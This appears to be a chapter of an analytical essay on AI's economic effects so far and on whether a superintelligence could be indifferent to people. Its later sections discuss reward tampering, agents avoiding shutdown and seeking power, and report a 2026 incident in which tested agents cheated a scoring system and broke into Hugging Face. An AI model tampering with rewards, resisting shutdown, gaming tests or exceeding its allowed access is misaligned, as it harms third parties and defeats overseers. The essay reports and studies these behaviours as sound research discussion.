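Outside software, many people use AI, but its effects are harder to find. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used it. To look for an effect on jobs, they used records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

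Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap. The change comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

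Several things other than AI could explain this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt technology firms. Remote work may have made it easier to send junior jobs abroad. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations also began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, which makes it harder to attribute the falls to AI alone.

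Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates or remote work were the cause. Education is harder to rule out, because the gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar schooling. Graduates may be struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, or AI may compete with them in particular because it is good at the written knowledge that universities teach. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. They call their results descriptive, and AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

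National productivity shows even less sign of an upheaval. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 3 per cent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, before growth slowed again. Carl-Benedikt Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) finds no comparable boom from AI so far. Smith describes recent productivity growth as decent but not amazing.

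### Shortfall, lag or limit

There are three main explanations for why such capable systems have had such small effects. The systems may fall short of superintelligence in important ways, so people still have to do the work the systems can't. Organisations may need years to make use of them. Or the effect may be near its limit, either because the rest of the economy holds it back or, as Chollet suspects, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. These explanations lead to different predictions, most clearly about what would happen if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

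| Explanation | If AI stopped improving now | If AI kept improving |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | Effects would soon level off | Effects would jump as systems became able to do whole jobs |
| Lag | Effects would keep growing for years as organisations changed | Effects would grow, but long after each new ability appeared |
| Limit | Effects would stay small | Effects would stay small even in organisations that had fully adapted |

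The software studies contain some evidence suggesting a lag in AI's benefits. Developers in the company that He and colleagues studied gained more the longer they used AI, and the researchers could not distinguish the effects of three successive generations of models. The gains were also large in projects begun since 2022 and barely visible in old ones, much as electricity helped most in factories designed around it.

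Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects on coding followed the release of major new models, as one would expect if the shortfall were the main problem. But their figures for software releases look more like a limit. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent and agents working alongside the developer raised them by another 20, compounding to 32 per cent. That is roughly the whole measured gain, so agents that work unattended seem to have added little so far. Those agents are the newest tools, however, and developers may still be learning to use them.

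Like electricity, which had a lag of nearly forty years, computers were slow to raise productivity. Companies invested heavily in them from the 1970s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow noted that the results were still missing from the productivity figures. The productivity boom came about a decade later. Research cited by He and colleagues found that the investment paid off only where firms also reorganised their work, trained their staff and let more people make decisions. ChatGPT is not yet four years old. If AI followed electricity's timetable from ChatGPT's release, the gains would become visible around 2060.

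AI could well be faster, because a firm can start using it without rebuilding its premises, and nearly half of American workers have already tried using it. But Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI hasn't disrupted your job yet*, expect the largest effects to come later, when organisations redesign entire workflows around machine judgment, with automated dealings between machines and continuous checks on the results. That requires data that different systems can share and ways for people to trust what the machines do, and most industries have neither.

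The lag explanation is weak because it can be used to excuse any number of disappointing years. We can test it by looking at the organisations that adopted AI first, which should keep pulling further ahead of their competitors if the explanation is right. A limit becomes the better explanation if their gains level off at a modest size even after a thorough reorganisation.

According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI's boost to economic growth to about half a percentage point a year, raising growth from 2 per cent to 2.5. He still expects AI to change jobs and social status radically. Growth at his rate would not amount to a Singularity, but after thirty years it would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

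All three explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for a true superintelligence. It would by definition have no shortfall in thinking, and it would reduce the lag if it could redesign workflows itself, though people would still have to accept the new arrangements. Only the limits would remain in full. Little can be learned about them from today's data, because in nearly every case AI is also held back by its inability to do some of the thinking that a superintelligence could do.

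### A Singularity that feels ordinary

Perhaps the change is already large and people have become used to it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had begun and would feel manageable to those living through it. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning that people soon expect them as a minimum. He predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which the mathematical results seem to bear out, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. Yet he thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

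Mowshowitz replies that people did all of those things in 1000 BCE. By that standard, nothing since the Bronze Age has made life wildly different, and almost no future in which people survive would either. He also doubts that people have got used to AI. He thinks most people are busy and do not know what is possible, so they take a few easy benefits and ignore the rest, which would be another reason for a lag.

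Whether a Singularity has happened depends on whether people can still rely on their earlier expectations, not on how life feels. Many people's expectations about what AI could do have failed badly, as Teslo's acquaintance found, but ordinary expectations about work, prices and daily life have mostly held so far.

Robin Hanson questioned how large the hidden change could be. Altman had written that some scientists already called themselves two or three times more productive, and Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz quotes an AI model's answer that pay follows contracts and bargaining, and lags behind technology by years. This explains why wages might not show the gain yet, but it does not confirm that the gain is real. The software studies give reason for caution, since someone who writes 17 times as much code may feel much more productive while releasing only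 30 per cent more software.

Altman is confident that people will adapt because they have before, especially when workers found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz objects that those workers could do things the machines could not. People cannot adapt in the same way to a system that is also better at the new jobs, or to one that takes resources they need to live.

He also rejects the argument that a Singularity will be mild because nothing dramatic has happened yet, and an example supports him. Suppose AI adds 0.1 per cent to national output in its first year and its contribution doubles every year. In the fourth year it adds 0.8 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic ups and downs. In the eleventh year it more than doubles output. The first four years would look the same if the contribution instead levelled off at 1 per cent.

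## Could a superintelligence have no interest in human affairs?

A superintelligence might be able to transform society yet have no goals about people. Whether such a system is possible depends on how intelligence and goals are related.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because the two can vary independently, like the axes of a graph. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligent machine could use that skill to cure diseases, count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to become stupid, which would not stay superintelligent for long.

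In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who use this thesis to predict disaster from AI rely on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that machines will overtake us is about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. But the claim that such machines could have any goal treats intelligence as only the skill of finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could reconsider its goals, so the second claim might not be true of it.

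The usual reply is that a system can evaluate a goal without being motivated to change it. A tobacco company's lawyer can understand the whole case against smoking and use that understanding to win over a jury. To reject its goals, a machine would need a standard to judge them by, which would normally come from its other goals. It would not need one if moral truths motivated anyone who understood them, but philosophers have disputed for centuries whether they do. Even if Müller and Cannon are right, indifference remains possible, because a machine that reconsidered its goals might either lose or gain an interest in people.

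The thesis is about which minds could exist, not how common indifferent ones would be. That depends on how the indifference arises, which could happen in at least five ways.

### Goals about something else

In the simplest case, a superintelligence would be indifferent to people because its goals concern something else. If developers rewarded a system only for finding mathematical proofs, finding proofs might become its only goal. People would then matter to it only when they helped or got in the way, for instance by using electricity it needed.

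Present methods do not clearly lead to a superintelligence with no interest in human affairs. Developers first train a language model to predict text, nearly all of it written by people, and then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Both stages expose the model to human concerns. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, suggests that AI might learn human values as accurately as it has learned human faces. Programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, and by that comparison, a system with no interest in people at all would be a very large error.

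However, a program that draws faces succeeds if its pictures look right, whereas a system could learn what people value and predict their reactions perfectly without sharing those values. Developers also increasingly train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can grade without human judgment. If training does produce this kind of indifference, it will most likely do so at that stage.

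### Satisfaction from the reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. A sufficiently clever system might find that the easiest way to get more is to tamper with the reward signal.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box applies a function, d: O → O, that replaces each observation from the world with one the agent chooses. If the reward is part of the observation, the agent can set it to the maximum, 1, and leave it there. An agent that deals with the world as it is will average less than 1.

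Suppose an agent normally gets a reward of 0.6 per step, and needs 100 steps without reward to reach the box. Using the box increases its expected total reward if it expects to run for more than 250 steps. If the agent thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the box exists, and needs the 100 steps to find out, searching still increases its expected total reward if it expects to run for more than 1,600 steps. An agent that expects to run for long enough will therefore look for the box even if it probably isn't there.

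Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent and argued that agents seeking reward would use the box, as would agents seeking to reach a goal, since the box can make the goal appear achieved. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents that seek to predict their observations would use it too, because the box produces more predictable observations than the world does. Agents that seek knowledge are the exception, because they would learn little from a box running a program they wrote themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments, though written in a formal style, are not complete proofs.

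The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who devised the ideal agent AIXI, thinks it would probably not tamper with its reward signal. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) compares tampering to taking drugs, which AIXI would avoid because an early death would leave it with little total reward. Whether he or Ring and Orseau are right about a particular system may depend on how safe its box is. A system that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to protect itself before enjoying its reward, so its lack of interest in people might not make it harmless.

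Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training, and AI systems sometimes cheat on their tasks, but this doesn't show that they value the reward itself. Training uses the reward to reshape the system, much as a breeder reshapes dogs by choosing which ones have puppies, and a dog can have the traits the breeder wanted without wanting to please the breeder. Most language models also receive no reward while people are using them, so they have no signal to tamper with. A system that kept learning from rewards while in use would be much closer to Ring and Orseau's agent.

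### Goals that end

A system might also have goals it can achieve completely, and stop once it has achieved them. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She argues that only goals about the distant future give a system a reason to alter the world drastically.

Much depends on how the goal is defined. Suppose a robot's goal is a probability of at least 99 per cent that there is a cup of tea on the table. It makes the tea, checks the table and stops. If its goal is to make that probability as high as possible, it never finishes. It could raise the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by adding a second camera to check the cup, then a guard for the table.

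Developers train AI agents on tasks that end, and the agents learn to signal when they have finished. Current methods may therefore easily produce this form of indifference. But that is little reason to expect society to stay unchanged, because a superintelligence's owner would presumably give it a new task when it finished one.

### No lasting goals

Some systems may have no goals that last beyond the current question. Grace describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat, moves to a slightly better one that might also open and close the windows, and ends with a machine that buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She uses "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of rules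 such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but it would have no tendency to become more ambitious, because none of its rules lead it to think about improving itself.

Hutter suspects that intelligence makes no sense without a goal, because rational thought has to be aimed at something. But a superintelligence could take its goal from each question it is asked and drop that goal once it has answered. Similarly, a translator can do brilliant work on a contract without caring whether either side signs it.

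Companies have commercial reasons to build systems with stronger goals. A company that can state an objective doesn't have to pay someone to break it down into questions. Grace thinks companies also have reasons not to build such systems, since a system that pursues an objective too hard will cause trouble for its owner. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

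Another argument for stronger goals is that inconsistent preferences put a system at a disadvantage, so a clever system would correct them until it behaved as if it were maximising a single quantity. Grace replies that trying to correct them may not help. In a simplified version of her example, a system prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples.

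Of the five forms, this one works most like today's language models, especially those that only answer questions. It is also the least likely to leave society unchanged, because people would use such a system for their own goals.

### Doubt

In *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Corabi suggests that a superintelligence might stop acting because of doubts it cannot resolve. People cannot prove that the world is real or that the future will resemble the past, but they get on with their lives anyway. Corabi argues that they can do this because of quirks of human psychology that a machine may lack. Extra intelligence would not resolve the doubts. If everything is an illusion, for example, any evidence to the contrary could be part of the illusion.

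Doubt about whether the world is real should not stop a system that weighs probabilities from acting. Suppose it sees only a 1 per cent chance that the world is real, and an action would do 10 units of good in a real world and nothing in an illusion. The action is worth 0.1 units on average, so it is better than doing nothing, and the same holds for any smaller probability above zero. Doubt about whether the past is any guide to the future is a more serious problem, because the system would then have no reason to expect good from an action rather than harm. But it would have no reason to prefer inaction either, so it would be paralysed only if it treated inaction as the default in such cases.

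A system could also stop acting because it found nothing worth doing. If a machine can reject its goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon think, it might reject all of them and find no replacements. Or it might keep postponing action forever. Hutter lists laziness among the open questions about AIXI, and remarks that immortality can cause it. For example, if a chest gains a gold coin every day and can be opened only once, an immortal agent that doesn't mind waiting always gets more by opening it tomorrow, so it never opens it.

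Present training works against this kind of paralysis. A model that froze would fail its tasks and get poor ratings, and its developers would train it to stop freezing. Models also learn from the writing of people who act despite their doubts. A machine designed to act only on what it could strictly justify would be more likely to develop the paralysis Corabi describes, but there would be little demand for such a machine.

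### Withdrawal

A system that withdraws from people may not be indifferent to them. It might find them tiresome, value being left alone, or have plans as ambitious as a conqueror's but directed elsewhere.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined this in *Golem XIV* (1981), which takes the form of lectures by a superintelligent computer built for the Pentagon to help fight wars. As its intelligence grows beyond the human level, Golem loses interest in military strategy, which it finds logically inconsistent, and turns to philosophy. It pauses its own development for a time so that people can still follow it, and lectures them on evolution and itself. Another military computer, Honest Annie, is far more intelligent than Golem and refuses all contact. Golem eventually stops talking too, and nobody finds out why.

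Lem said that curiosity was the only trait Golem shared with people. That trait makes Golem a knowledge-seeker, the one kind of agent that Ring and Orseau did not expect to use a delusion box. Curiosity also explains why Golem would leave people behind, since it would run out of things to learn from them.

The science-fiction writer Tracy R. Atkins makes a similar case in a nonfiction piece, *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* (Atkins, 2012). Atkins finds it conceited to assume that AI must either love us or hate us. People rarely talk to ants, go to war with them or help them build better nests, and someone who woke up beside an anthill would just move away. In the same way, a superintelligence might wall itself off from humanity or leave Earth at the first opportunity, wasting all the money people had spent on creating it. Atkins thinks its lack of interest might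 grow as the gap in intelligence widened.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a gap in intelligence alone would not make a machine lose interest in people. A machine a million times as intelligent as us could still be fascinated by us, just as some people spend their lives studying ants. The comparison with ants also leaves out how much a new superintelligence would depend on us. People can leave an anthill without the ants' help, but a machine in a data centre runs on people's electricity and would need rockets to leave Earth.

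### Minds that turn inward

A superintelligence could withdraw from human affairs without physically leaving if it lived in a world it had made. Hutter imagines a society of minds that run as software inside a simulated world, perhaps beginning with copies of human minds. He describes two ways it could grow. In an outward explosion, the society turns more and more matter into computers and soon competes with people for resources. In an inward explosion, it uses a fixed amount of matter and turns that into better and better computers.

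Outsiders could follow an inward explosion for a while by recording events and playing them back in slow motion. But if the simulated world ran a thousand times as fast as ours, each of our days would add nearly three years of history to the recordings. Eventually the recording equipment would fall behind, and people could measure only the machine's general physical properties. Even a complete recording might be useless, because efficient storage removes every regularity from data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise.

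Hutter doubts that outsiders would still recognise what they saw as intelligence. He compares their view to watching a black hole from a safe distance, as a physical curiosity rather than an event in society. The inhabitants might not notice an explosion either. If their minds and surroundings sped up equally, life would feel the same to them, except that the outside world would seem to slow down.

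This intelligence explosion would cause no upheaval apart from its need for computers. Each new generation of hardware has to be manufactured, and Hutter expects people to do less and less of that work as machines design both the computers and the factories. The process would stop when the computers were as good as physics allows. Until then, the superintelligence would need the world's chip industry, but it would want nothing else that people make.

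Hutter observes that people increasingly explore virtual worlds rather than new real ones, because they can design the virtual ones as they please and because expanding into the deep sea or space is expensive. A simulated society might stay in its virtual world for the same reasons, but his account of competition suggests that it would not. If many minds share limited computing power, those that want more will tend to get more and make more copies of themselves. Minds content with a fixed share may be possible, but in time competition would make them rare, whatever the society's first members wanted. Hutter thinks a single mind, or a society that tightly controlled its members, might be more peaceful.

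### What AI agents do without a task

No existing system is a superintelligence, but researchers have begun to leave AI agents without a task and watch what they do. The largest of these studies, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), gave ten language models the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained work that needed doing, including overdue decisions and gaps in the records. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each, the instructions were as open as "Do what you want."

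| How the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and carried on until the limit | 80.3% |
| Read the files, then chose to stop | 2.7% |
| Wrote only generic or trivial files | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

The agents were busy but achieved almost nothing. They looked at the records in 97 per cent of the runs and spent more than a quarter of all their turns rereading files. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files instead, 86 per cent of the runs produced something. That looks like the behaviour of systems with no lasting goals. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one, so the researchers counted some would-be questions as idleness.

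Most of the ten models were small or old, and newer ones may be less passive. In another test, the researchers told agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model used only in this test, took on some of the outstanding work in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with about 3 per cent for the nine other models.

More capable models have also found plenty to do in other studies. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each, giving them a memory and a way to message the operator. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects every time. In one run, o3 designed a new algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three runs, mostly about its own nature. The other models varied more, and some ran experiments on themselves. None asked for greater abilities or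 tried to keep running after the session ended.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours. The agents built towers, invented sports and laid out patterns with blocks. They learned from these activities, and afterwards generally did better than newcomers at tasks such as building a tall tower quickly. One agent finished a model of a spiral galaxy, said that it was resting on the edge, and answered each of the next few prompts with a single full stop.

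The instructions account for some of this activity. Szeider's prompt described an agent "designed for continuous exploration", and a file on the island told the agents that they were curious and easily bored. In *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents living in an open online world, self-initiated activity stayed low, partly because the set-up initially included instructions against autonomy and gave the agents almost no way to earn money.

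Agents' choices also seem to come from their training. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, changkun describes repeatedly giving two coding assistants an empty computer and no goal. Claude always programmed Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, and Codex always made a to-do list app. This was one developer's informal test, but both choices are standard programming exercises, as we might expect from systems that learned from other people's code.

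When AI agents choose their own activities, they often choose something for people. In AI Village, a public experiment, a group of agents works for several hours a day towards goals such as reducing global poverty. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents are sometimes free to pick their own goals, and have chosen to hold philosophical conversations with humans and to build a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that they also made art and news digests during one such week in October 2025.

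The nearest thing to Golem's turn to philosophy happens when AI systems talk to each other. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) recounts that Anthropic let copies of Claude 4 converse with almost no instructions and found that they drifted towards what the company called a "spiritual bliss attractor". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same drift in models from several companies, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They reached the spiritual stage in the first half of a long dialogue and stayed there.

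Anyone could interrupt these systems' idleness or bliss by giving them a task. They also needed outside software to keep them going. On the island, a program prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped, and Szeider's software restarted its agents after every reply. Without such a program, a present-day language model does nothing between prompts.

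## Would an indifferent superintelligence leave people alone?

A superintelligence pursuing its own aims could harm people without having anything against them. The usual argument for expecting this, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008, is that systems with very different goals would all have reason to survive, keep those goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom made a similar list in 2012 that also included better technology. Writers on AI call these instrumental goals, because a system seeks them in order to achieve something else.

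A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to acquire more computers, and the land and electricity to run them. It calculates nothing while it is off, so it would also have a reason to stay on. Anyone who gave it a different goal would end the calculation, so it would have a reason to keep people away from its program. But people need the same land and electricity, and they can turn the machine off. Bostrom, who used the pi example, called catastrophe for humanity a plausible default outcome of superintelligence.

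### When a system would stop

How many resources a system would acquire depends on how much it gains from having more and how much it loses by acquiring them. Suppose it wants one particular result, and n units of resources give it a probability of success of 1 − 2^(−n). One unit gives it a 50 per cent chance, two give it 75 per cent, and the nth unit adds 2^(−n). If acquiring resources has no downside for the system, it never stops, because every unit adds something. If acquiring each unit is as bad for it as a 0.001 drop in its probability of success, it stops at nine, because the ninth unit adds about 0.002 and the tenth would add slightly less than 0.001.

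The system cares no more about people in the second case than in the first. It stops because acting has a drawback for it, which might be the time or energy required or the risk that somebody fights back. A little concern for people would have the same effect. If taking resources had no such drawback, but each unit taken did harm that the system weighed at 0.001, it would again stop at nine. An indifferent system has no such concern, so only its circumstances can restrain it.

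The pi machine's goal is different because more digits are always better. Suppose each unit of resources is worth 0.002 to the machine, however many it already has.

| Cost of each unit | Units taken by a system that wants one result | Units taken by the pi machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |
| 0.000001 | 19 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 6 | None |

If resources became a thousand times cheaper, the first system would take only ten more units. The pi machine takes either everything or nothing, so a modest fall in costs could turn it from harmless to very dangerous.

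### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They describe the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between them by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward. They assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and plays perfectly for its rewards. They then define the power of a state s as:

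Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which it can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards, which represent different goals, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state therefore gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there on average across those possible goals.

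If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can go directly to any of ten states and stay there has a power of 0.91, and with a hundred such states the power is 0.99. More options always give more power on this measure, but each one adds less than the last.

The theorem applies, for example, to an agent that can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown.

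Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice offers a copy of every option another offers, and possibly more, then the first choice is best for at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards, ignoring ties. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this fraction to at least three-quarters in one of the original examples. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

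Real agents do not act perfectly and rarely know everything about their surroundings, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases. Turner extended the theory to learned behaviour in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The proof also doesn't cover the step that matters most to people, which is whether optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that they would, and say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to take it from others.

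### Having power and pursuing it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If a superintelligence's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources or improving itself would delay the milk. Even the pi machine might have reason not to interrupt its calculations. If it stopped for a year to double its computing power, it would get more calculating done overall only if it then ran for more than another year.

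Some people reply that getting resources would cost a superintelligence much less. Gallow answers that a cost is something a system doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low already assumes something about its desires. This is true of some costs, but others depend mainly on ability. If a system needs half as much electricity and time to build a factory, its costs are lower as long as it has any other use for either.

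Gallow then asks what a superintelligence would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He supposes that how much it likes each possible world is random and independent of how much it likes any other. Given any two options, it is then equally likely to prefer either one. He finds three biases when there are more options, or when one choice leads to another.

- It is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome may be very good or very bad by its standards, whereas one that could turn out in several ways averages them, and an average is less often the best thing available.
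- It is more likely than not to keep its present desires in many simple decisions, because new desires might lead it to choose something it now dislikes.
- It tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices, because it then has more chances to find something it likes.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Suppose the system can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. All else being equal, it is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing it. He also stresses that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will very probably say neither.

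In an online exchange with critics, Gallow adds that two of these biases conflict for plans that involve gaining power. There are many such plans, because power brings later choices, but they tend to leave more to chance. He doesn't know which bias is stronger.

These results refute the idea that nearly any goal would lead to a struggle with people. They are less reassuring about the goals a real system might have, because desires drawn at random have no pattern. Knowing that such a system values a world with a million paperclips would not help us guess whether it values one with a million and one. A system that really wanted paperclips would value all the worlds with many paperclips, and steel would help to bring about most of them. Gallow concludes that we need to find out what desires AI systems will actually have.

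### From power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power may be useful and that many systems may pursue some of it, but he denies that this shows they would pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he would find money useful too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

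That comparison cannot reassure us about an indifferent superintelligence, which by definition does not share those values. Thorstad has a better argument, that training is unlikely to produce such a system. He notes that examples of AI learning badly wrong goals often involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand far more about what people want. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a system can answer such a question correctly and still act differently when carrying out a task.

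His criticisms of the theorem are more damaging. The theorem shows that many goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but an agent could avoid shutdown in order to keep helping people. Counting options can also give absurd results. The shutdown state in the example above could be replaced with a hundred harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. Thorstad calls this Dreamland. The highest reward would then fall in Dreamland in 100 out of every 103 orders, so nearly every agent should choose to go there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a clever agent would see that all these states amount to the same thing, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

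Rearranging rewards also doesn't show which goals are likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues concede something similar, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they add that this may be hard.

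Other philosophers have questioned separate steps of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a system can be rational about means without preserving its goals. This challenges goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that held up best in Gallow's analysis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether existing accounts support the version that implies danger.

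### Small and local goals

Grace also objects that taking over would require too much effort and too many resources. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. She thinks the same is true of nearly all human goals. Taking over the world might well be easier for a superintelligence, but it would have to be easy enough to go from a ridiculous plan to the best one available. She imagines superintelligent systems working within the law to increase Amazon's market share. In her scenario, people buy enormous amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it's too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

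She adds that the usual argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to companies. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can. This causes problems, but people have so far kept them under control. Grace mentions the obvious reply that companies consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. A company also needs air and food for its staff, whereas a superintelligence might not.

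Grace's argument is a strong reply to the fear that every goal leads to conquest, but a weaker reason to think people would be safe from smaller harms, because a system can do a lot of damage without taking over anything. The Amazon systems might legally buy up farmland for warehouses and, if electricity were scarce, outbid households for it. Even a system whose goal lasted only a week could hurt anyone in its way during that time.

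### The Hugging Face break-in

Something like this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents used the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 took part in the attack.

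METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They therefore seem to have attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of an instrumental goal, information about the scoring, rather than out of hostility to the company. Their final goal was also very local, since it concerned the result of a single test.

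The agents must have understood more about morality than a machine that knows only keys and chests. A LessWrong discussion of the report quotes one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and the others could probably have recognised this too. This weakens Thorstad's argument from the moral understanding of language models, at least when a system is working towards a score rather than answering an ethical question.

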